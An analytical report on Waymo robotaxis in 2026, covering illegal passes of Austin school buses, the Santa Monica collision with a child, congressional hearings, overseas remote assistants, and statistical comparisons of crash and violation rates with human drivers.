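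Koopman relied on NHTSA's early description of double-parked vehicles, but his argument works just as well for the line of cars the NTSB described. Waymo's own researchers support the general principle. Scanlon and colleagues include "managing occlusions," or allowing for what may be hidden from view, among the ways drivers avoid conflicts, and write that the most effective drivers actively anticipate trouble.

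Waymo's defenders reply that 17 mph was already slow. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* argued that a human would probably have hit the girl too, and asked what more the car could have done: "Go even slower? Honk every 20 feet?" CleanTechnica pointed out that Waymo's comparison assumes a human driving no faster than 17 mph to begin with. A driver at the 25 mph limit would probably have hit her much harder.

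It is unclear how many drivers go that fast past a school at drop-off. One Autopian reader who lives near a middle school wrote that congestion keeps everyone there below 10 mph. Another reported seeing parents text while driving at more than 30 mph outside their children's school. Both may well be right about their own streets, but we can't infer from their comments how fast people normally drive on 24th Street at 8:30 a.m.

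Many people drive faster, which is a good reason to think that replacing them with Waymo's cars might help. But it is a poor answer to Koopman, because Waymo describes its own benchmark as a careful, competent driver. Such a driver treats the speed limit as a maximum and sees a line of tall vehicles beside a school as an obvious reason to stay well below it.

Slowing down would also have delayed the car very little, since passing 100 feet of stopped cars at 12 mph instead of 17 takes less than two extra seconds. A robotaxi that slowed this much beside every parked car in a city would be a nuisance, but it could slow only near schools at drop-off, because the locations are fixed and the time is regular. Koopman has the stronger argument here, even if Waymo is right about how quickly its car reacted.

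Waymo now has a model that might be able to address the question. In June, Waymo (2026) announced Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. The company says ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids a conflict in the first place. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model repeatedly simulates how the situation could develop and selects actions that should lead to expected, safe outcomes. It favors actions that maintain its preferred speed but also keep enough distance for a collision to remain avoidable. When events no longer fit its plan, evidence against the plan builds up until the model makes a new one.

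Schumann and colleagues tested the model on a lead car that brakes, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to yield at an intersection. They adjusted it by hand to match human behavior in the first two situations, then applied it unchanged to the third. It reproduced many features of how people respond, but none of the tests involved a pedestrian, let alone a child hidden by an SUV. An earlier model they built on did deal with uncertainty about what an obstruction might hide.

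Waymo did not revisit the Santa Monica collision when it announced ReD. A useful test would start the simulated driver at the corner of Pearl Street and let it set its own speed past the line of cars. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial license, so outside researchers could try this, but they would need the car's recordings to reconstruct what a driver could have seen.

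## February 2026: expansion, Congress and public reaction

On 29 January, the day NHTSA published its notice about the Santa Monica collision, Waymo announced that it would begin carrying passengers to and from San Francisco International Airport, according to KQED. On 2 February, it announced that it had raised $16 billion. On 4 February, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered senators' questions about school buses and the girl struck in Santa Monica.

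### $16 billion and ten cities

The funding round valued Waymo at $126 billion, including the new money, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Alphabet remained the majority investor. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) noted an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the total. Waymo confirmed that Alphabet was taking part but did not confirm the amount.

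If that report is right, outside investors put in only about $3 billion. They had probably settled most of the terms before 23 January, since a round this size takes time to negotiate. The valuation is therefore weak evidence that investors had considered the two investigations and decided they didn't matter.

In mid-February Waymo's 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week and provided over 400,000 rides, or about 19 per car per day. Weekly mileage had roughly doubled since NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October. At the same rate of violations per mile, the cars would illegally pass about twice as many school buses each week.

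Waymo served six metropolitan areas at the time: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. According to Blad, Waymo had announced in November that it would expand next to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which would bring the total to ten. The company also said it was preparing for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London.

Three of the next four cities are in Texas, so they have the same school bus law that Waymo's cars had broken in Austin. Waymo could open in all three before the state began enforcing its authorization requirement in May.

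Waymo told investors and the public in an announcement that its safety record was "statistically superior to human driving," with 90 percent fewer serious injury crashes over 127 million miles. Jared Middleman of Dragoneer predicted in the announcement that Waymo would be "the safer and more convenient choice for families everywhere." The announcement does not mention the December recall or either incident under investigation.

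The crash figures could not have settled the questions those incidents raised. Based on Waymo's pace of driving in 2025, the data covering 127 million miles probably ended in early autumn, before most of the known Austin violations and well before the collision. An injury rate also excludes violations in which a car passes a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone.

Waymo did not say that the investigations had delayed any launch or that any launch depended on their outcome. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) describes expansion as an internal company decision. Specialists in 12 kinds of safety assessment report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to the Waymo Safety Board. The board consists of the chief product officer, one of the co-chief executives and Peña. Waymo does not change its software, fleet size or service areas without this review.

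Nobody from outside the company sits on the board, and two of its three members have products or a business to run, though the process may still be rigorous. Peña also told the senators that the board must approve every software update before Waymo deploys it. If so, the board approved the August release that Waymo later blamed for the school bus fault. Its approval of a new city is therefore limited evidence that the cars will handle school buses there.

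Peña also cited an audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's safety case program met industry standards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Auditing how a company builds and maintains that argument is useful, but it does not test how the cars behave beside a school bus.

Waymo had commercial reasons to keep expanding. Liedtke (2026), in *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*, describes well-funded rivals backed by Tesla and Amazon trying to catch up. Pausing during school hours or delaying a launch in Texas would have given them a chance to do so.

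### What senators asked Waymo's safety chief

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on 4 February mainly to discuss federal rules for driverless cars. In *Hit the Road, Mac* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained that a confusing mix of federal and state laws was keeping safer vehicles off the market. The incidents made the hearing more awkward for Waymo. *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) previewed Peña's appearance as a defense of the company's record after the two investigations, although his written testimony mentions neither school buses nor Santa Monica.

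Cruz raised both about an hour into the hearing, according to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). He asked what safeguards Waymo had added since the Austin incidents and how it verified that they would protect children who ride school buses.

Peña replied that Waymo was evaluating every event and had already made many software changes to "dramatically improve our performance." In January the company had claimed only a "material improvement." He also mentioned Waymo's thousands of weekly school bus encounters and the lighting data from Austin.

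He did not answer the part of the question about verification and gave no failure rate from before or after the November update. Cruz, whose state had recorded two dozen violations, did not press him.

Cruz then asked what lessons Waymo drew from the Santa Monica collision and how a human driver might have performed. Peña said he was grateful that the girl could walk away. He said the car had detected her as she came out from behind "a parked SUV" and had reacted faster than Waymo's model of an attentive human, so he believed Waymo had "mitigated harm." The NTSB later found that the SUV was waiting in line at a stop sign.

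Peña was answering a question about braking, and his answer may be right. But he did not say how fast the car should have been going past a line of vehicles outside a school, and Cruz moved on to how many lives driverless cars might save.

Another witness, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina, was asked how safe is safe enough. He proposed comparing an automated system with a human driver in the same situation, with competing technology, and with the last system that failed, and said the standard should keep rising. For the Santa Monica collision, Waymo had offered a comparison with a human driver. For the school bus violations, a comparison with its earlier software would have been the most useful, but Waymo had published no figures for it.

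Smith also argued that the best guide to the safety of a driverless car is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. In his view, a company whose technology fails can still act responsibly by explaining what went wrong, how it is dealing with the harm and what broader lessons it has learned. Peña's answers on the school buses fell short of this standard. He described evaluating, collecting data and changing software, but did not say why the cars had kept passing buses after the recall.

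Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that NHTSA could provide the necessary oversight. She said the agency had lost 25 percent of its staff and had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and that its automation office had at one point had only four people. NHTSA had nonetheless opened its Santa Monica investigation within five days of the collision. Staff shortages seem more likely to matter later, when the agency has to review the video and reconstructions it requested from Waymo.

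Cantwell also objected to the binding arbitration that Waymo's riders agree to, which keeps disputes out of court. Peña said this was outside his expertise. Pedestrians have not agreed to those terms, so the issue matters more for Waymo's passengers than for children on the street. When asked who would be liable for a software or hardware error, Peña and Tesla's witness said their companies would take responsibility, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

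### Remote assistants in the Philippines

Senator Edward Markey asked about remote assistance at the hearing. The day before, he had written to Waymo and six other companies, complaining that companies had given the public little information about this work, including whether it was done in the United States (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In response to his questions, Peña disclosed that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines.

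SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes Peña as saying, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." Markey called the overseas work a safety issue. The Eno Center reported that he also raised cybersecurity and the loss of American jobs. The senators probably did not know that an agent's wrong answer had sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin three weeks earlier, because the NTSB did not publish its account of the error until March.

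The objection soon became bipartisan. On 16 February Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman from Georgia, asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy to investigate. He warned in his letter that overseas workers might influence or even directly control cars without understanding English, American road signs or traffic law (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). He named school zones among the places where this could be most dangerous.

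Waymo answered some of this in its reply to Markey, dated the next day. The company requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local driver's license and have upper-intermediate English, and it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Only a US-based emergency team can prompt a stopped car to move, at 2 mph and for a short distance, to get it off a fast road. Waymo had never done this outside training.

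Companies can choose not to use overseas remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that all the remote specialists at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work in Texas and Pennsylvania. But staff in the United States also make mistakes, and the agent who made the East Oltorf Street error worked in Michigan. Risk also depends on how much control remote staff have. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which is considerably more control than Waymo gives its remote staff.

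Markey had also asked for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and for figures on how often Waymo's cars request help. Waymo declined to provide either. It wrote that such details were confidential business information and that disclosing them would harm its competitive position and create a national security risk.

That is hard to accept for an incident like the one in January. The NTSB described it publicly two weeks later, including the agent's one-word answer, without revealing anything a competitor could obviously use. NTSB rules restrict what companies taking part in an investigation may release, which might have been a good reason for Waymo to say nothing about this case, but Waymo did not give that reason. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars need help.

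On 31 March Markey published his findings and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would also introduce a bill setting standards for where agents work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report. The reporting rules might improve school bus safety the most, because they could reveal errors that no camera had caught.

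### Arguments over a federal law

Supporters and opponents of a federal law on driverless cars both used the incidents to support their positions. Madden (2026) reported in *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* that lawmakers who wanted a law said uneven state oversight and several high-profile failures showed the need for uniform rules. Cruz and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, both wanted to put such rules into the surface transportation bill, the periodic law that funds roads and transit. Peters said that driverless cars would have accidents and that Congress should weigh those accidents against about 40,000 road deaths a year.

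In *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, Cantwell (2026) also wanted federal rules, but with strong oversight, and was unsure that the transportation bill was the right place for them. She said that a safety case must not become a checklist.

Waymo's proposal would have required companies to document a safety case, including evidence that their cars perform important driving tasks safely. If stopping for school buses counted as one of those tasks, Waymo would have needed evidence that its cars did it safely before putting them on the road. But Waymo already maintained a safety case when it released the software it later recalled. A legal requirement would help mainly if regulators examined the evidence and could reject it, and judging by Cantwell's figures, NHTSA might not have enough staff to do that.

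The company also wanted a national repository of safety data, "such as crashes and vehicle miles traveled." A repository limited to those would not have included any of the Austin violations. Congress could easily fix this by adding traffic citations, which Waymo already receives and pays.

The harder disagreement was about preemption, or how far a federal law should stop states and cities from making their own rules. Smith warned that preemption could prevent states from "getting unsafe vehicles and unsafe drivers, human or otherwise, off the road." Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, said a federal framework should complement rather than replace the 26 state laws on deployment. Smith replied in effect that the wording mattered more than the intention, since he had read many versions of preemptive language and found the effect of all of them unclear.

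Texas could not withdraw an authorization that it did not yet enforce, so a federal minimum standard might have protected children in Austin. California, however, took Cruise off the road within weeks of a serious crash, and a badly written federal law could remove its power to do that. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law covers vehicle safety and leaves drivers to the states. A self-driving car that passes a school bus falls under both, so Congress would have to decide which regulators could stop it.

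Markey also promoted a bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, to define when and where automated systems are safe to operate. At the hearing he focused on its application to Tesla, but it is relevant to both Waymo cases. Depending on the bill's wording, Waymo might have had to justify including streets beside schools at drop-off time, or encounters with stopped school buses, in its operational design domain.

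### School districts, unions and residents

School districts had less power than Congress and could only ask Waymo to stay away during school hours, as Austin and Atlanta had. Atlanta also urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop, Blad reported. This was sensible, but it meant bus drivers had to watch for the robotaxis' mistakes. State law also prevented Austin's city council from ordering a pause.

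The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented traffic violations by Waymo cars around its buses. Waymo runs a large service there, so this could be a good sign if enough of the district's buses were recording.

In Santa Monica, the strongest demand came from Peter Finn and Victor Mineros, who lead Teamsters California. They asked the California Public Utilities Commission to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely and called the federal investigation a "horrifying wake-up call," according to Santa Monica Next. "Robotaxis threaten workers' jobs and are now terrorizing our kids," they said.

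The Teamsters union represents people who drive for a living, so it had an interest in the outcome. That does not make its safety concern wrong, and it was right that cars kept passing school buses after the recall. But an indefinite suspension across California was a drastic response to one low-speed collision whose cause investigators had not yet determined. The commission could instead have asked Waymo to slow its cars near schools or keep them away at drop-off.

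Some local parents defended the company. Leonora Camner, of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, said she was extremely relieved that the child was not seriously hurt, but she considered distracted and speeding human drivers the more persistent threat. She cited Waymo's consistent speeds, quick reactions and strict compliance with stop signs. She argued that more Waymo cars would make the streets safer for children if the city also redesigned its streets to slow traffic.

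Camner wanted lower speed limits, a position compatible with criticism of Waymo because a 15 mph zone that covered more of 24th Street would have required the Waymo car to slow down as well. City officials had announced no change in policy when Santa Monica Next published her comments.

Billy Riggs, the University of San Francisco researcher who had defended Waymo over some of the Austin violations, told KQED that in recent months the company did not have "a great track record of being overtly transparent with their data." He was referring to December, when its cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power outage.

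Waymo disputed that criticism as it applied to the collision. A spokesperson said in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) that the company had prepared a statement and given the details to a local journalist on the same day it told NHTSA. This makes the five-day gap before its blog post look less like an attempt to hide the news, though the post still did not mention the school. Semafor's headline wrongly called the collision the first reported accident involving a person, since a Waymo car had stopped on a teenager's foot in Arizona two months earlier.

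MacCarthy thought public anger could influence Waymo where regulators had not. He told Blad that a reputation for risking schoolchildren's lives would be "a terrible black eye" that the company did not want. Such pressure may have encouraged Waymo to work with Austin ISD, but by February it had not persuaded the company to accept the district's pause.

The two cases also reached legislators in states where Waymo did not yet carry passengers. Public testimony in the Oregon legislature's 2026 session includes two news articles printed on 6 February. One is the School Transportation News report on the Austin violations. The other, *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica* (Awan, 2026), includes NHTSA's early description of the collision and Waymo's comparison with a human driver.

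## How the robotaxis compared with human drivers

When reporters asked about school buses, Waymo often cited its record on pedestrians. In December the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It repeated the figure to FOX 7 Austin in January and said it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance" around school buses, better than that of human drivers. Koopman pointed out that Waymo had claimed only to be investing in such performance. In December, though, it had said outright that its cars did better than people.

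Judging Waymo's record with pedestrians and with school buses requires different evidence. Its robotaxis could injure very few pedestrians and still illegally pass stopped school buses, because almost all illegal passes end without a collision.

### Waymo's share of Austin's violations

Austin ISD issued more than 7,000 stop-arm violations between the start of the school year and mid-January, including 24 to Waymo. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, conceded to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's share looked like "a small drop in the bucket."

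The totals for ordinary drivers are rough. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports 8,000 illegal passes between mid-August and 10 February. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told the publication that the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders. The 7,000 figure covers only about half a school year, so it doesn't show that drivers have improved.

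Koopman objects that Waymo has very few cars. He puts its Austin fleet at 200, so 24 violations come to 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates that illegal passing is "more like a 1% problem" among human drivers, given roughly 700,000 residents in the area and about two cars per household. With 2.3 people per household, there would be about 600,000 cars, and 7,000 violations would come to 1.2 for every 100, which is consistent with his estimate. On this basis, he suggests in a later post that Waymo's record is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers.

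### The comparison per mile

A robotaxi covers far more miles than a private car because it is in service most of the day. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces Koopman's tenfold gap to a little over twofold.

Mileage figures for Austin itself allow a better estimate, though neither Koopman nor Waymo has published one. Waymo's cars had driven 3.22 million miles there without a human driver by June 2025, according to EVMagz. The total reached 10.722 million by December and 21.064 million by June 2026. If mileage grew steadily, the cars drove about 5.4 million miles between 19 August and 14 January, excluding three weeks of school holidays. Twenty-four violations over that distance is about 4.4 per million miles.

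*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers covered 9.44 billion miles in the Austin urban area in 2024, excluding freeways. That is about 3.3 billion miles over the same number of school weeks, so their 7,000 violations come to 2.1 per million miles, about half of Waymo's rate.

However, the urban area extends well beyond the school district, and the district's cameras can catch only drivers who meet its buses. If people drove only half of those miles in the district, their rate would be 4.3 per million, almost the same as Waymo's. Some of Waymo's miles may also have been outside the district, which would make its true rate higher.

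Time of day probably matters too. Robotaxis carry people home from bars and restaurants when no school buses are running, whereas commuters drive at about the time children are going to school. If Waymo's cars met fewer stopped buses per mile than other cars did, the mileage comparison makes them look better than it should.

Up to mid-January, Waymo's cars were probably between one and two times as bad as local drivers. Koopman's tenfold estimate is too high, but the figures do not support Waymo's claim that its cars did better.

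### Before and after 17 November

Waymo could reply that this average includes violations from before it had updated the fleet. The same mileage estimates give the following rates for each period:

| Period | Known Waymo violations in Austin | Estimated miles in school weeks | Violations per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 17 November 2025 | 19 | 3.7 million | 5.1 |
| 18 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 1.7 million | 3.5 |
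| 15 January to early March 2026 | 0 | 2.6 million | 0 |

The six violations in the second period include the one on 14 January, which is almost certainly missing from the district's count of 24. If the November update had changed nothing, Waymo would have had about nine violations in those weeks, and six or fewer would occur by chance almost one time in four. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the update worked.

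Waymo's record was much better in the third period. At the old rate, its cars would have passed about 13 buses, and luck can't plausibly explain a drop to none. But the count of zero is right only if the district's 25th ticket was for 14 January and no later cases are still under review. According to Peña, Waymo had made many other software changes by February, so one of those may have caused the drop.

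Violations by other drivers also seem to have fallen. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations by late November, or about 480 a week, according to NewsNation. If the total of 8,000 by 10 February is also for mailed citations, the district mailed about 1,300 in the next eight school weeks, or about 160 a week. That is a drop of two thirds, while Waymo's known violations fell by about half.

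The district may have had a backlog of cases, or the two totals may not be comparable, since one counts citations and the other counts drivers. But if something reduced everyone's count that winter, part of Waymo's improvement did not come from its software. NHTSA's later finding on incidents after the fix, reported by Reuters, also suggests any improvement may have been limited to Austin.

### Violations per stopped bus

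The right measure is the number of violations divided by the number of times a vehicle met a stopped bus and had to wait for it. A driver who never sees a school bus can't break the rule, however many miles they drive. This measure would remove the guesswork about district boundaries and working hours, and allow meaningful comparisons between cities or software versions.

An encounter with a school bus should count only if the bus has its signals on, the vehicle is on a side of the road where the law requires it to stop, and the vehicle has room to pass. Counting cars stuck behind another stopped car would lower any driver's violation rate, because those cars can't break the rule.

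Waymo has not published this rate. Peña's figure of "thousands" of school bus encounters a week nationwide allows only a crude estimate.

Austin accounted for about a tenth of Waymo's miles in late 2025. If it also accounted for a tenth of the weekly school bus encounters, and "thousands" of encounters means 2,000 to 9,000, Waymo's cars met 200 to 900 school buses a week there. After the update, they committed about one violation per school week, or one for every 200 to 900 encounters. The true failure rate would be higher if many of those buses were moving rather than stopped.

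Nobody has a matching figure for human drivers, because the district's system picks out vehicles that pass the bus and doesn't count those that wait. Someone could produce one by counting both in a sample of the bus video. Waymo's Safety Board looked at some figures on human violations before it approved the recall, so the company has attempted a comparison. Waymo could publish it to support the claim that its cars do better than human drivers.

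### Repeat offenders and a shared driver

Pickford had another reason for taking Waymo's 24 violations seriously. He told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable than a Waymo robotaxi."

The 98 percent figure is much weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because most ticketed drivers would avoid a second violation anyway. If nobody learned from a ticket and every car had the same 1.2 percent chance of a violation per semester, about 99.4 percent of ticketed drivers would still have no second violation that semester. A first violation comes, on average, halfway through the semester, which leaves about a 0.6 percent chance of another.

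The actual repeat rate of 2 percent is more than three times as high. People who pass one bus seem more likely than others to pass another, perhaps because they are careless or commute along a bus route. The fines may still deter some of them, but Pickford's statistic can't show that they do.

Comparing one person's record with the whole fleet's is also unfair. The cars share software, so in one sense a single driver committed all 24 violations, and 23 of them were repeats. But that driver covered about as many miles as 1,300 private cars would in the same weeks. At Koopman's rate for local cars, those 1,300 would have had about 15 violations, and the last 14 would not count as repeat offenses because different people would have committed them.

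Criticizing Waymo for how long the violations continued is more useful than comparing it with the 98 percent. A ticket can change the behavior of only the person who gets it, but Waymo's cars share a driver, so the company can correct them all at once. Its violations should therefore stop abruptly once it has found and fixed the cause, yet they continued for at least two months after the November update. If the later violations had other causes, as the wrong answer from a remote assistant on 12 January suggests, Waymo had several problems to fix.

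### Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo has much better evidence on pedestrians. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's safety data, average human drivers would have been in 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, and Waymo's cars were in seven, a reduction of 93 percent.

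Waymo calculates the human rate by dividing the number of police-reported injury crashes in the areas where it operates by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. It adjusts the result to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also raises the rate because it assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

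Waymo's count of seven is small, but the gap is so large that the benchmark would have to be badly wrong for the advantage to disappear. The usual 95 percent range for a count of seven is about 3 to 14, which means a reduction of 84 to 97 percent if the benchmark is right. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would still be 89 percent.

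The figures for other injuries point the same way:

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death, all cities | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury, Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Austin, where three or four would be expected from the benchmark, even though cameras there repeatedly caught them illegally passing school buses.

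Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Waymo. Since then, the mileage has nearly quintupled and the reduction has barely changed. Reviewers did not check each later update, but Waymo lets anyone download the mileage and a list of the crashes, with links to the reports NHTSA publishes.

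### What independent researchers could confirm

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, which most people would not, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

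The researchers found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, and the rate for injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The injury-crash figure is very close to Waymo's own, though they used a different method.

Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, too few to confirm Waymo's claim about pedestrians. Waymo's pedestrian crash rate was about a quarter of the human rate, but the 95 percent range ran from 97 percent below the human rate to 69 percent above it. The result is therefore compatible with Waymo's claim, but also with no advantage at all. The Austin sample was even smaller, with two crashes in 555,000 miles, a rate 3 percent higher than that of human drivers.

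The study is also a preprint, and its data end in December 2024, eight months before the software release that Waymo blamed for the school bus fault. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports because no rule requires companies to publish how far their cars drive. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show the cars are safer "on a limited scale," but that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

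Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, part of its work with the insurer Swiss Re. The study found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent car models. Claims data avoid the problem of crashes going unreported to the police, but Waymo's involvement makes the study less independent than the one from IIHS.

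### Children

Waymo's pedestrian figures are not broken down by age, so they do not show whether its cars avoid children as well as they avoid adults. Children are shorter, move less predictably and are more likely to be hidden by a parked car. The cars' quick reactions might give them a larger advantage over human drivers when the pedestrian is a child, or the cars might predict children's movements badly.

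The Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited by KQED. The first was evidently in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a car stopped on a teenage passenger's foot. The boy went to the hospital with moderate injuries.

An officer overheard the boy say that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. Waymo told *The Washington Post* that the boy had opened the door while the car was going 35 mph. Whichever account is right, the case has little in common with a child running into the road and is more relevant to how the cars let passengers out.

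There is no human rate for children to compare with the robotaxis' two contacts in well over 170 million miles. That count also leaves out near misses, such as when a robotaxi accelerated past an Austin school bus just after a student had crossed in front of it.

Collision records are even less useful for judging safety around school buses. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, according to an NHTSA statement carried by FOX 7 Austin. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is roughly one death for every 890 billion miles, more than 3,000 times as far as Waymo has driven. Waymo's cars have not hit a child beside a school bus, but that is almost no evidence of how safely they drive around one, so violations are the only practical measure.

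### Does a good average excuse a specific failure?

Koopman thinks a robotaxi must match a careful driver in each specific situation, so he considers the pedestrian record irrelevant. He imagines a driver contesting a ticket for passing a stopped school bus by saying they had done it dozens of times without hitting a child. No court would accept that defense, and he sees no reason to accept it from Waymo.

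By this standard, matching Austin's drivers would not be enough. Their 7,000 violations include those by drunk, distracted or impatient drivers, and a careful driver hardly ever passes a loading bus. Teoh and colleagues similarly note that the average human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving, so beating it does not make a car safe.

No driver could meet Koopman's rule if it applied to every situation, though, because even an excellent driver does worse than other drivers in some situation, if it is defined narrowly enough. Koopman partly deals with this by applying his rule to clear-cut situations that a reasonable person would easily control. Stopping for a school bus with flashing lights is one of the clearest of these.

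The counterargument is that the total number of injuries matters most. Waymo estimates that its cars had prevented at least 841 injuries by June 2026, and argued earlier that year that they were preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days. It also cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that deploying driverless cars early could prevent more harm than waiting until they are much better than human drivers. One of Koopman's readers wanted the approach that saves the most lives, and said that nearly everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day.

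Waymo's estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same number of miles. That is doubtful, since robotaxis drive some miles empty and some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home. But at the reported injury rates, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injuries increased. The cars have therefore probably reduced injuries overall, even if the estimate of 841 is too high.

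This argument is stronger against the pause Austin ISD wanted than Koopman allows. A pause during the district's hours would have removed about 650,000 Waymo miles over ten weeks. Waymo's figures for Austin imply that average human drivers covering those miles would have had nearly two more injury crashes, most of them minor, and about a one in nine chance of a serious one.

The pause would also have prevented perhaps 10 to 15 illegal passes. That would have offset the added risk of serious injury only if about one pass in a hundred seriously injured a child. At that rate, the 7,000 violations by Austin's other drivers would have seriously injured about 70 children in half a school year, which is very hard to believe given the national death figures. Unless Waymo's passes were far more dangerous than other drivers', the full pause might have caused slightly more harm than it prevented.

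Waymo's overall record is a good reason for cities to want robotaxis, but it doesn't justify leaving the cars' behavior around school buses as it was. Waymo could have easily reduced the risk by making its cars wait beside every stopped school bus until it left, without taking any cars off the road. The RAND argument doesn't address this option, because it compares deploying early with deploying later.

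A total also leaves out who bears the risk. A child crossing to a school bus, unlike a Waymo rider, hasn't chosen to take it. Koopman writes that Waymo may like the odds, but "it is not their gamble to make." Pedestrians don't choose the risk from other cars either, which is why the law sets rules that drivers must follow however well they think they drive.

### Old miles and new software

Koopman also objects that earlier software drove most of the miles in Waymo's record, before the change in predictions that Waymo blamed for the school bus fault. He argues that if such a failure got through Waymo's testing, other dangerous ones might too.

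Waymo answers that researchers often pool different versions of a safety technology, as IIHS did when it combined automatic braking systems from several manufacturers to measure their overall effect. Splitting the miles by software release would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable conclusions. Waymo also points out that recent miles make up a larger share of its total because its fleet has grown quickly.

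The newer data are strong evidence that the newer software has not lost most of its advantage in avoiding pedestrian injuries. Through the end of December 2025, Waymo counted five crashes that injured pedestrians, against 66 expected. The June 2026 figures therefore add two crashes, against 27 expected, over about 100 million miles. Waymo drove nearly all of those miles after the August release. So few crashes would be very unlikely if most of the advantage were gone. One of the two should be the Santa Monica collision, since Waymo reported minor injuries.

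The objection still holds for rare situations and for future software. A release that handled school buses badly could add dozens of violations without changing the injury rate, as happened in Austin. Waymo writes that its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the system is safe enough, and that it decides this through internal reviews before each release. Those reviews did not prevent the release of the August software, and Waymo has not published results showing how well later versions handle a stopped school bus.

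## March to December 2026: later incidents and the inquiry into the recall

### The violation of 25 March

On 25 March 2026 a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin ISD bus while children were boarding. It was the first known violation in Austin since 14 January, and came four months after Waymo had finished installing its fix. The district reported the incident, and the NTSB added it to its investigation of Waymo's cars and Austin's school buses, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

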